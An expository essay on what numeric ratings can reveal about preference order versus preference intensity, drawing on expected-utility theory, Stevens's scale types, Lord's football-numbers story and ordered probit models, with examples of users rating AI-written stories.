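# What a numeric rating can identify: the order of a person's preferences and their intensity

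## What does it mean to prefer one thing more strongly than another?

People give numeric ratings to films, hotels, their own pain and, increasingly, the outputs of AI systems. Review sites average these ratings, and AI developers use them to train reward models, programs that learn to score a system's outputs as human raters would. Some of these uses require only the order of a person's preferences (which item they like better), but others require preference intensity, or how much better they like it. Economists and psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether intensity can be measured and what would count as measuring it.

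Suppose a user reads three AI-written stories and gives A two stars, B four and C five. As long as this user never gives fewer stars to a story they like more, the ratings show that they prefer C to B and B to A. But their preference for B over A may not be twice as strong as their preference for C over B, even though the gap in stars is twice as large. Researchers usually model this with two things they can't observe: a latent utility for each story, which is a number for how much the user values it, and a reporting function that turns utilities into stars.

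Suppose the user's utilities for stories A, B and C are either (0, 9, 10) or (0, 1, 10). Both sets agree with the order of the stars. If the user has the first set, a reporting function that turns 0, 9 and 10 into two, four and five stars explains the ratings. If the user has the second, a function that turns 0, 1 and 10 into those same stars explains them equally well. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can show which is correct. Economists call a quantity identified when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. The ratings identify the order of the three stories but not the sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

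The gaps can change what a user chooses. Suppose a user must choose between B for certain and a coin toss that yields A on tails and C on heads. If the user goes by average utility, the toss is worth 5 under either set of numbers, while B is worth 9 under the first set and 1 under the second. A user with the first set would therefore take B and a user with the second would take the toss, though both gave the same stars.

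Ordinal information is the order in which a person ranks items. Any increasing transformation of utility preserves it, such as one that changes the utilities of A, B and C from (0, 9, 10) to (0, 1, 10). Cardinal information concerns the relative size of utility differences. Only a positive affine transformation preserves it, which multiplies every utility by the same positive constant and then adds another constant. For example, doubling (0, 9, 10) and adding 20 gives (20, 38, 40). The step from A to B is still nine times the step from B to C, and B still beats the coin toss between A and C, by 38 to 30. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also a positive affine transformation.

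A utility difference has meaning only if someone specifies what the user would do or judge differently if the gap were larger. In *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, Bouyssou and Vansnick recall a survey question that asked whether one would prefer inheriting 400 million over 200 million more intensely than inheriting 300 million over 100 million. The economist Mark Machina remarked that he would answer by asking what the question meant.

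Economists generally held Machina's view long before he wrote. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and his successors found that the theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of the available goods, and textbooks stopped covering intensity. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, break the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal that ranking. One can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A utility number can only summarize preferences and still reflect their intensity, if the preferences themselves include comparisons of the gaps between options.

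The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* objects more bluntly that measurement needs an objective unit and psychological magnitudes have none. This proves less than it seems to, because each of the following procedures builds its unit from the person's own answers.

### Choices between lotteries

The best-known procedure comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. A lottery, in their sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Their theorem, in its modern form, starts from four conditions on how a person ranks lotteries:

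- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if C is better than B and B better than A, some mixture of chances of C and A is exactly as good as B for certain.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the person prefers. A user who prefers B to A also prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C.

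The theory now depends mostly on the last condition, but Fishburn and Wakker (1995) point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly. The omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

Anyone who meets the four conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. Some function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average of u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function whose averages rank the lotteries the same way differs from u only in its zero and its unit.

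The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. We set the utility of A, the worst story, to 0 and that of C, the best, to 1. We then offer the user a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise, and vary p until the user no longer cares which they get. That p is the utility of B. Star ratings could not distinguish a user whose utilities for A, B and C are (0, 9, 10) from one whose utilities are (0, 1, 10), but the lotteries can, because the first user stops caring at 90% and the second at 10%.

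They seem to rank gaps as well. Take four outcomes w, x, y and z, and suppose the user prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

If B replaces both w and z, A replaces x, and C replaces y, this becomes the earlier coin-toss question. By simple algebra, a user who keeps B has a larger utility step from A to B than from B to C. The later argument was mainly about whether this shows that the user prefers B to A more strongly than C to B.

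### Comparing the gaps directly

One could instead skip the lotteries and use a person's comparisons of the gaps between options as the basic data. Pareto noticed that a consumer might know which of two changes pleased them more, but he set the idea aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange revived it in 1934, but his proof was faulty. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the mathematician Franz Alt repaired it in 1936, using an ordering over pairs of options and proving one of the first theorems to derive a utility function from such an ordering.

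Suppes and Winet's *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955) gives a fuller version with eleven axioms. Several apply familiar conditions to gaps, requiring that the person can compare any two gaps and that the comparisons do not run in a circle. Others make gaps behave like lengths. If two adjoining gaps are each no larger than their counterparts in another adjoining pair, their sum is no larger than that pair's sum. Between any two items there is a third exactly halfway. Enough copies of a smaller gap will always span a larger one.

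We can locate B on a scale from A to C by repeatedly finding stories that the user places halfway between two others. If A is 0 and C is 10, the first halfway story is at 5. If B is better than that story, the next one is halfway between 5 and 10, and so on. For the user with utilities (0, 9, 10), B is better than the stories at 5, 7.5 and 8.75 and worse than the one at 9.375, so four rounds place it between 8.75 and 9.375. With enough rounds, the numbers become unique up to a positive affine transformation, as they do with lotteries.

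The method needs many stories. Suppes and Winet concede that a set of six items cannot satisfy their axioms. With only A, B and C, the judgement that the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C rules out the ratings (0, 1, 10) but allows both (0, 9, 10) and (0, 6, 10).

Baccelli and Mongin point out that the numbers are unique only if we measure gaps by subtraction. Suppose we replace each utility u with 2 to the power u, so that (0, 9, 10) becomes (1, 512, 1024), and measure gaps by ratios instead. The step from A to B is now a factor of 512 and the step from B to C a factor of 2, so the new numbers represent the user's judgements just as faithfully. If we subtracted them, however, the second step would look larger, at 512 against 511. Lottery utility has the same limitation, since it is unique only within the expected-utility formula. The phrase "nine times as strongly" therefore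 always depends on a convention for combining the numbers, even when the person is completely clear about which gap is larger.

The economist R. G. D. Allen held in 1935 that no act of choice could express these judgements, which left introspection as their only source. Suppes and Winet were more willing than most economists to rely on introspection, and they defended it for fields such as welfare economics. But they also proposed a choice that could express the judgements. In their example, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer, and she can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She will presumably make the trade that gains her more.

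The same method would work with vouchers for stories, but with a limitation. A user who holds A and D can trade A for B and end up with B and D, or trade D for C and end up with A and C. The choice reveals which gain is larger only if the value of a story does not depend on what comes with it. If B and D are near-duplicates, a user may refuse to trade A for B however much they like B. Suppes and Winet acknowledge this difficulty and compare it to the problem that a taste for gambling causes for measurement with lotteries.

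### Paying for the difference

A third procedure uses money. Suppose the user has A and can pay to replace it with B, and in a separate transaction has B and can pay to replace it with C. Suppes and Winet define the larger gap as the one for which the user will pay more. In place of money, they would accept work or any commodity that the user always wants more of or always wants less of. By that reasoning, minutes of waiting would also work.

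Suppes and Winet assume only that payments rise with utility differences, not that they rise in proportion. If a user pays nine dollars to move from A to B and one dollar to move from B to C, we can infer that the first step is bigger. We can infer that it is nine times bigger only if we also assume that each dollar paid reduces the user's utility by the same amount. That may be nearly true for small sums, but it is false for sums large enough to change how someone lives.

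Patrick Suppes himself, writing with Duncan Luce in 1965, noted that the method also brings in a quantity from outside the set of things being compared. In Baccelli and Mongin's restatement, a person must rank amounts of that quantity the same way whatever else they have, and for any two items, some exact amount must make up for the difference between them. The first requirement is easy to accept for dollars and stories, but harder for hours of work, which a person may welcome in one situation and dread in another.

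### Does lottery utility measure strength of preference?

These procedures need not agree. Suppose a user judges the step from A to B equal to the step from B to C, and would pay the same for each. Strength of preference then gives A, B and C the values 0, 5 and 10. Suppose the user is also cautious about risk, and ranks lotteries by the average square root of those values, which are 0, 2.24 and 3.16. B for certain is worth 2.24 and a coin toss between A and C is worth 1.58, so the user chooses B. The lottery method now puts B at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the first step about 2.4 times the second. The user's choices still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and are consistent with the user's own judgements.

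The standard objection to inferring intensity from gambles is that the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern only how a person ranks lotteries, not how much more strongly they prefer one thing to another. Without a further assumption, we can therefore interpret a difference in their function u only in terms of attitudes to risk. Daniel Ellsberg was the first to spell out, in 1954, the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the word "utility". In the same year the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in Quiggin (2002), *Expected utility*, warned against confusing their function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the objection its sharpest form in 1957. Misleading statements about the theory were still appearing decades later, and Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory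 of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, gave them as a reason for writing.

Defining utility as whatever the lottery procedure measures does not help either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that, on such a definition, an agent who satisfies the conditions maximises expected utility by construction. The definition is legitimate, but it leaves open whether utility in this sense measures how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another.

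Bouyssou and Vansnick prove exactly what further assumption is needed. Suppose every lottery has a certain equivalent, meaning a guaranteed outcome that the person finds equally good. Then lottery utility and the utility that represents gaps coincide, up to a positive affine transformation, if and only if the certain equivalent of a coin toss always lies midway in preference between the two prizes. The cautious user doesn't meet this condition, because they find the toss between A and C as good as a story at 2.5, which is a quarter of the way up rather than halfway.

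Bouyssou and Vansnick also offer the most interesting reply to the objection. A person who accepts the four conditions as a standard of rational choice, and who can compare at least some gaps, might explain a difference between their two utilities by regret, disappointment, the thrill or dread of gambling, or trouble grasping probabilities. But every formal theory of these influences that Bouyssou and Vansnick knew of violated the expected-utility conditions, so a person who stays within the conditions cannot appeal to them. Accepting the midpoint requirement therefore adds little to what the person has already granted. This reply shifts the burden of proof, but the cautious user is still logically possible. Bouyssou and Vansnick argue, in effect, only that nobody has explained why a rational person would be like that.

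Experiments give the objectors only weak support. Most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between a person's lottery utility and their utility from judgements of gaps, and participants attributed the differences to the presence of risk. But one of those studies, by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville in 1983, found differences just as large between two lottery utilities elicited from the same people by different methods, so differences of that size can arise even when both methods use lotteries.

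Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, traced the problem to expected utility. They measured the utility of money in four ways. The first used judgements of strength of preference, with no risk and no choice. The second, the tradeoff method, used choices between risky prospects. The third and fourth asked people what certain sum was as good to them as a gamble, with a probability of one third in the third method and two thirds in the fourth. When the researchers analysed the results with expected utility, the first three methods agreed but the fourth did not. In prospect theory, people weight probabilities unevenly, and the distortion is typically slight at one third and greatest at two thirds. Once the researchers corrected for this distortion, all four measurements agreed.

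That is evidence that the gap between risky and riskless utility comes largely from how people treat probabilities. It does not refute Luce and Raiffa, whose point was about what the conditions imply. The agreement is an empirical finding about money, and an earlier study found something similar for time spent with migraine, but it may not hold for stories.

Probability weighting can also make the coin toss misleading. Suppose a user's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 4.5 and 10, so the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B. If the user gives a 50% chance of C a weight of only 0.4, a coin toss between A and C is worth 4 to them, and they keep B, which is worth 4.5. An observer who assumes expected utility would wrongly conclude that the step from A to B is larger.

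## What do a person's ratings show if their use of the scale is unknown?

Even a perfectly consistent person's ratings don't show how large the differences in their utilities are. Suppose a user gives a story the same rating every time they read it, and never gives a lower rating to a story they like more. Each rating is then g(u), where u is the user's utility for the story and g is their reporting function. Because liking comes in more degrees than a rating scale has categories, g stays flat over a range of utilities and steps up at each threshold, the utility level at which the user moves to the next category. We know only that g never falls as utility rises.

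Now take any strictly increasing function h. Replace every utility u with h(u), and replace g with g ∘ h⁻¹, which first undoes h and then applies g. The new pair gives each story the rating

(g ∘ h⁻¹)(h(u)) = g(h⁻¹(h(u))) = g(u),

which is the rating the user actually gave. The new reporting function never falls as utility rises either, because neither g nor h⁻¹ does, so we have no grounds for preferring the old pair.

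For example, suppose a user on a five-star scale adds a star at utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A story with a utility of 5 gets three stars. If we cube the utility and the thresholds, the story's utility becomes 125 and the thresholds become 8, 64, 216 and 512, so the story still gets three stars. The thresholds were evenly spaced before, but now the last gap between them is more than five times the first. Any new story would also get the same rating in both versions, so more ratings would not help us choose between them.

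A lone 7 out of 10 therefore doesn't show how much the user values the story. For any utility the story might have, some reporting function turns it into a 7. One person might give a 7 to the worst story they ever finish, and another might give it to the best. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the example that Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839, which has no clear meaning until someone names the unit. We could look up the unit for Stendhal's weight, but a rating of 7 has no unit to look up.

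Two different ratings from the same user show which story the user prefers, as in the opening example. The order also shows that some gaps in preference are larger than others. If a user gives three stories a 2, a 5 and a 9, the gap between the 2 and the 9 contains the gap between the 2 and the 5, so it must be larger. But when neither gap contains the other, the ratings don't show which is larger. A user who gives four stories a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 9 may see a bigger difference between the 1 and the 2 than between the 3 and the 9.

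A tie shows only that two stories fall in the same interval. Anyone who rates eleven stories on a ten-point scale has to produce a tie, even if they are not indifferent between any two of them. Tied stories can also be far apart in utility. If the user gives a 7 to everything with a utility between 40 and 70, then stories at 41 and 69 tie even though they differ by 28, while a story at 71 gets an 8 even though it is only 2 above the story at 69.

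The top category has no upper limit. A user who gives a story 10 out of 10 and then reads one they like far more can only give another 10. Even if we knew all of this user's thresholds, we still wouldn't know how much they value either story. The bottom category has the same problem because it has no lower limit.

Even with evenly spaced thresholds, rounding can distort the differences between utilities. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, a study of how people rate machine-written text, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) consider a rater whose utilities run from 0 to 5 and who rounds each one up to a whole number of stars. Stories with utilities of 1.9, 3.1 and 5 would get two, four and five stars, like the three stories in the opening example. The first two stories differ by two stars but only 1.2 in utility, while the last two differ by one star but 1.9 in utility.

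Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend continuous scales, such as a slider from 0 to 100. A slider reduces rounding and breaks most ties. It doesn't achieve their other aim, which is to avoid treating ordinal ratings as cardinal, because the proof does not depend on the number of categories. Suppose one user has utilities of 20, 60 and 90 for three stories and reports the square of each divided by 100, which gives slider positions of 4, 36 and 81. Another user has utilities of 4, 36 and 81 and reports them unchanged. The two users give identical ratings, even though the larger gap in utility is between the lower two stories for the first user and between the upper two for the second.

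### What do verbal labels add?

Many scales attach words to their categories. Suppose the third of five categories is "acceptable", and a user chooses it or a higher one exactly when they would rather read the story than read nothing. The threshold between the second and third categories is then the utility of reading nothing, which we can set to 0. Even a single rating now shows whether the user prefers the story to reading nothing, so the label in effect adds reading nothing to the user's ranking. A "neutral" label can also help locate the zero if the user takes it to mean that they are neither glad nor sorry to have read the story, but the category covers an interval, and the zero could be anywhere inside it.

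A reference point fixes the zero of a utility scale but not its unit. Cubing every utility leaves 0 where it is and keeps positive utilities positive, but it turns utilities of 1 and 2 into 1 and 8. Both stories are still better than nothing, but we can't say that one is twice as far above nothing as the other.

Labeling two points on a rating scale does not determine what the ratings between them mean. We could set "acceptable" to 0 and "the best story I have ever read" to 100, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water. But a thermometer also needs a rule for marking the degrees in between. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens explains that equal intervals of temperature are marked by equal volumes of expansion. A rating scale has no measurable quantity like volume that we could use to space the ratings evenly.

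Suppes and Zinnes show that fixing two values can still leave a third free to vary widely, even if a person can rank the gaps between items. They assign the values 1, 1.5 and 3 to three items. If we fix the first two values, the third can be any number above 2, because the upper gap only has to be larger than the lower one. If the person can only rank the items, the third can be any number above 1.5. They add that with twenty or more items, and no gaps that are very large or very small, a ranking of the gaps comes close to fixing all the values.

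Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want raters to see examples of the best and worst possible outputs, so that different people's ratings share the same endpoints. They think this is feasible for translation but not for stories, because good stories are too diverse. Even where it is feasible, shared endpoints don't determine how a rater spaces the categories between them. They also note that careful wording can encourage raters to space the categories equally but can't guarantee that they will.

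### Which statements about ratings are meaningful?

Stevens was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members never agreed, mainly because they had different ideas of what measurement was. Stevens proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different types of scale, which differ in how far we can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

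| Scale | What we must be able to determine | Changes that preserve the scale | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football players' numbers | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Any increasing transformation | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Any positive affine transformation | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
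| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Multiplication by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

Each type of scale must meet all the requirements of the types above it. Ratings are an ordinal measure of one person's utility. The utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices between lotteries form an interval scale.

Suppes and Zinnes turned this idea into an exact test. They call a change that preserves the scale an admissible transformation, and a numerical statement meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Suppose today's highest temperature is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore meaningless. Statements about ratios of temperature differences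 are meaningful, because converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is a positive affine transformation, which leaves those ratios unchanged.

By this test, we can meaningfully say that a user rated one story above another, but not that the gap between two ratings is twice the gap between two others, because we could relabel the categories in a way that keeps their order and changes the gaps. Calling the second claim "meaningless" in this technical sense implies only that we can't infer the utility gaps from the ratings. The gaps may still be real and matter a great deal, and other evidence may reveal them.

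The test applies to whole statements rather than to operations such as addition. With temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, it is meaningless to say that the highs on two days add up to more than the high on a third, but meaningful to say that January's average high was above February's, even though averaging also involves adding temperatures.

If ratings are only ordinal, comparing their means is usually invalid. Squaring every rating, for example, preserves the order but can change which of two groups has the higher mean. The median is safer because any increasing transformation leaves the same story in the middle of the ranking. But Stevens warns against interpolating within a category, which rules out treating a story as, say, halfway through the fours.

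### May one average ordinal numbers?

Stevens was less strict than many of his followers. He wrote that, strictly speaking, psychologists ought not to compute means and standard deviations on ordinal scales, but he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He thought outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. Textbooks nevertheless turned his table into charts of permitted tests, and some statistics programs blocked analyses that did not suit the declared scale type. Researchers who evaluate machine-written text, by contrast, have mostly treated the steps on such rating scales as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using these scales did so, and only one of them justified it.

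The most famous attack on the rule is a comic story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). Professor X teaches his students never to average test scores, but secretly does it himself. After he retires, he sells football players' numbers from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers originally loaded into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. For a random sample of 1,600, that is ten standard errors too low, which has a probability below 1 in 100 whatever the distribution of the numbers, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that nobody can add or multiply football numbers, the statistician replies that the calculation doesn't depend on what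 the numbers stand for.

Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, replied that if we add players' numbers, three copies of Bob Smyth, who wears number 2, equal one Joe Faguda, who wears number 6. This is a fair joke, but it doesn't explain why the statistician's conclusion seems so sensible. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give a better answer. The test concerns how far the machine favours low numbers, which is a different property from the players' identities, and they prove that the mean measures it on an interval scale. Lord's story is therefore consistent with Stevens's rule. Lord accepted in 1954 that a conclusion about a merely ordinal property needs other statistics if it is to hold whatever scale one uses.

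A review site's average star rating can be useful even if its owner doesn't know how stars relate to utility. If the owner suspects that someone has planted fake reviews, a sudden drop in the average is good evidence. The average is also the right thing to compute if the owner wants to predict next month's average. Using the average is doubtful only when the owner concludes from it that readers get more utility, on average, from one author's stories than from another's.

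Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, so it is not a fixed attribute of data. They describe a raffle at a reception where the winning ticket was number 126. One guest correctly used the number both as a label, when she compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, and as a count, when she then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room.

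This is a good objection to choosing statistical methods from a chart. But the guest could treat 126 as a count only because she knew the rule that had produced it, which was that the organisers handed out tickets in order, starting from 1. With ratings, the corresponding rule is the reporting function, which we don't know.

Velleman and Wilkinson's other main argument comes from the statistician John Tukey. An instrument with small systematic errors does not give a true interval scale, but keeping only the order of its readings would discard much of the information in them. Tukey imagined a badly calibrated postal balance that ranks parcels correctly but distorts the differences between them, and he recommended correcting its readings. That is sound advice for a balance because we can check it against known weights. Stevens would probably have agreed, since he wrote that averages of ordinal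 data are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Both sides can therefore accept averages of ratings as estimates of average utility if the distortion is small. But by the proof above, one person's ratings fit an evenly spaced scale and a badly distorted one equally well.

Velleman and Wilkinson advise analysts to run the analysis first and then ask whether the data could plausibly have the kind of scale that the conclusion requires. Anyone who averages stars to compare utilities would therefore need to find out, using evidence from outside the ratings, how evenly people space their thresholds.

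## What do ordinal-regression models add to the ratings?

Readers disagree about the same story, and one reader may give it three stars today and four next month. Ordinal regression uses this variation to estimate how far apart the thresholds and the stories are. If a reader always gives a story the same rating, we can't learn from those ratings how they space their thresholds.

Suppose many readers each rate story i once, on a scale with K categories. We write a reader's utility for the story as

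u = mᵢ + sᵢε,

where mᵢ is the story's mean utility, ε is random noise and sᵢ is the spread, which determines how much the noise matters for that story. Let F(x) be the probability that ε is at most x. We assume for now that all readers share the thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ₋₁ (one fewer than there are categories). A reader gives a rating of k or lower when u is at most the k-th threshold, which happens when ε is at most (threshold k − mᵢ)/sᵢ. Therefore

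P(rating ≤ k for story i) = F((threshold k − mᵢ)/sᵢ).

Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 gives the probability of a rating of exactly k. The model is called ordered probit if F is the normal distribution, and ordered logit if F is the logistic distribution, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The formula also covers one reader who rates the same story many times, in which case the noise represents changes in that reader's liking rather than differences between readers.

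For example, suppose stories A, B and C have mean utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the noise for each is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the thresholds are −1, 0, 1 and 3. The model predicts these ratings:

| Story | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.9% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% | 2.50 |
| B | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 47.7% | 2.3% | 3.34 |
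| C | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 68.3% | 15.9% | 3.98 |

The average rating rises by about 0.8 stars from A to B but only about 0.6 from B to C, even though the two gaps in mean utility are equal.

An analyst who sees only the percentages can work backwards to the thresholds. 15.9% of readers give A one star, and a standard normal variable falls below −1 with that probability, so the lowest threshold must be one standard deviation below A's mean. By the same method, the four thresholds are at −1, 0, 1 and 3 relative to A's mean, at −2, −1, 0 and 2 relative to B's, and at −3, −2, −1 and 1 relative to C's. All four numbers fall by 1 from each story to the next, so the means are equally spaced. The four-star category is also twice as wide as the two- or three-star category. The model therefore seems to recover the spacing of the thresholds from the ratings alone.

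### Which of the numbers are conventions?

The formula uses only the ratio (threshold − mean)/spread. Suppose we multiply every mean, threshold and spread by a positive constant b, and then add a constant a to every mean and threshold. The ratio becomes

(a + b × threshold − a − b × mean)/(b × spread),

which equals the original ratio. The ratings therefore can't show where the zero of utility is or how large its unit is, and analysts have to fix both by convention, or "normalise" them.

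Analysts fix the location and scale of utility in different ways. In *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, Jackman recommends either anchoring one threshold, usually at 0, or dropping the constant term from the formula for utility. A further constraint fixes the dispersion of the noise. *Is the treatment beneficial?* explains that this is needed because adjusting the thresholds and coefficients can cancel any change in the noise's standard deviation. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2014) instead set two thresholds to 0 and 1 and estimate the mean and spread. All these choices are harmless because they leave the relative sizes of utility gaps unchanged.

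Setting one story's spread to 1 is one of these conventions, because it only chooses a unit. Doing the same for every story is easily mistaken for a convention too, but it requires assuming that readers disagree equally about all the stories, which may be false.

Counting the unknowns shows why one story's ratings can't determine its mean. On a scale with K categories, the percentages of ratings in each category must add up to 100, so only K − 1 of them can vary freely. The model has K + 1 unknowns, which are K − 1 thresholds, a mean and a spread. If we set the mean to 0 and the spread to 1, we can always choose the K − 1 thresholds to match the percentages exactly, so the mean of 0 is our assumption and not an estimate from the ratings.

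Bond and Lang illustrate the problem with two invented groups. In group A, 55% of people call themselves "not too happy", 25% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In group B the figures are 55%, 30% and 15%. If we fit ordered probit to each group separately, the model sets both means to 0. The estimates then differ only in the threshold for "very happy", which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in group A and 1.04 in group B. To compare the groups' means, we must assume that both use the same thresholds.

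Several stories with shared thresholds can supply more free percentages than there are unknowns. Ratings of N stories supply N(K − 1) free percentages. The unknowns are N means, N spreads and K − 1 thresholds, less the two that we fix by convention. The number of percentages minus the number of unknowns is therefore (N − 1)(K − 3). On a like/dislike scale this is negative, so we have to add an assumption, such as equal spreads. On a three-point scale it is zero, and the model fits any set of ratings in which every category is used. The ratings can fail to fit the model only if the scale has four or more categories. In the example above, three stories on a five-point scale supply 12 free percentages for 8 unknowns.

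Some researchers estimate a separate spread for each item. *CzeLex*, a dataset of ratings for 9,601 Czech words, reports both the ordinary standard deviation of each word's ratings and an estimate of the underlying variable's spread. The two can differ because the top and bottom categories have no outer limits, which hides some of the disagreement at the ends of the scale. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* examines English word ratings in which people agreed most about the words they found most familiar, but that pattern did not hold for the other two qualities they rated.

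### Can ratings show that the noise is normal?

Psychologists used an early form of ordered probit called the method of successive intervals, which they traced to the work of L. L. Thurstone. Stevens distrusted the method and called its assumption of normality "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", because it seemed to turn an ordinal scale into an interval scale simply by assuming normality.

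Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, replied that the assumption is testable. We can always find thresholds that make one story's ratings look normal, but the same thresholds may not work for another story. Let z be a threshold's distance from a story's mean, measured in units of that story's spread, as we worked out for A, B and C. If the model is right, then for any two stories

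z for B = (s_A/s_B) × (z for A) + (m_A − m_B)/s_B.

If we plot B's values against A's, with one point for each threshold, the points must therefore lie on a straight line. The line's slope gives the ratio of the spreads and, once we know the slope, its height gives the difference between the means. Adams and Messick prove that ratings fit the model exactly if and only if the points lie on a straight line for every pair of stories. The means, spreads and thresholds are then unique up to a positive affine transformation.

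The test can rule out a wrong shape for the noise. Suppose we treat the ratings in the table as if the noise were logistic. The four thresholds are then at −1.67, 0, 1.67 and 6.61 for A and at −3.76, −1.67, 0 and 3.76 for B. Plotted against each other, these thresholds do not lie on a line, so with enough ratings we could reject ordered logit. The error would matter little here, because the gaps averaged over the four thresholds are still nearly equal, at 2.07 from A to B and 2.17 from B to C. Adams and Messick cite earlier work that likewise found the estimates insensitive to modest departures from normality.

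This is a good answer to the objection that normality is an unwarranted assumption. But a successful test shows only that there is a scale on which every story's utilities are normally distributed. It doesn't show that equal distances on that scale represent equal differences in preference intensity.

### Where does preference intensity come in?

Suppose each reader's true utility is eᵘ rather than u, and each threshold is eᵗ rather than t. As with the cubed utilities earlier, every rating stays the same, and so does every percentage in the table.

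Replacing u with eᵘ does change the mean utilities. If u is normal with mean m and standard deviation 1, the mean of eᵘ is e to the power m + ½, so means of 0, 1 and 2 become about 1.65, 4.48 and 12.18. The step from A to B is now 2.83, and the step from B to C is 7.70, which is 2.7 times as large. The thresholds move from −1, 0, 1 and 3 to about 0.37, 1, 2.72 and 20.1.

We can also reverse the inequality. If we replace each utility u with −e⁻ᵘ, which is another increasing transformation, the means become −1.65, −0.61 and −0.22, and the step from A to B is 2.7 times the step from B to C. More generally, replacing u with eᶜᵘ, for a positive constant c, makes the upper step eᶜ times the lower one. Increasing c makes that ratio as large as we like, and using −e⁻ᶜᵘ instead makes it as close to zero as we like. The gaps between the stories' medians change in the same ratio, so the long tail of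 very high utilities that exponentiation creates does not explain these changes.

The equal gaps in the original model came from the assumption that noise adds to utility, with the same shape and spread for every story. In the exponentiated model, noise multiplies utility, so readers disagree more, in absolute terms, about better-liked stories, with standard deviations of 2.16, 5.87 and 15.97. If readers' disagreement grows in proportion to how much they like a story, only the exponentiated model describes their preferences.

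Additive normal noise is defensible if a reader's mood, attention and tastes each contribute a little, because the sum of many small independent influences is roughly normal. But if the influences multiply one another, their product is roughly log-normal, which is the distribution that exponentiating a normal variable produces. Such transformations can even reverse which of two distributions has the higher mean when their spreads differ. Bond and Lang see a similar difficulty with happiness surveys. The distributions of happiness we find plausible depend partly on how much happiness we think extra income brings, which is one of the main questions the surveys are supposed to answer.

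Memory researchers have had the same argument about spread. In 2007, Mickes, Wixted and Wais asked people to rate, on scales with 20 or 99 points, how strongly they remembered studied and unstudied words. Ratings varied about 25% more for studied words than for unstudied ones, and the researchers inferred that memory strength does too. In *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent*, Rouder, Pratte and Morey answered with three models that fit such data equally well. If memory strength is normally distributed, its standard deviation for unstudied words is 0.8 times that for studied words. If we exponentiate strength, the ratio is 0.11. Another increasing transformation makes it 1.1, so memory strength varies more for unstudied words. Finer scales don't help, for the same reason that a slider doesn't help with stories.

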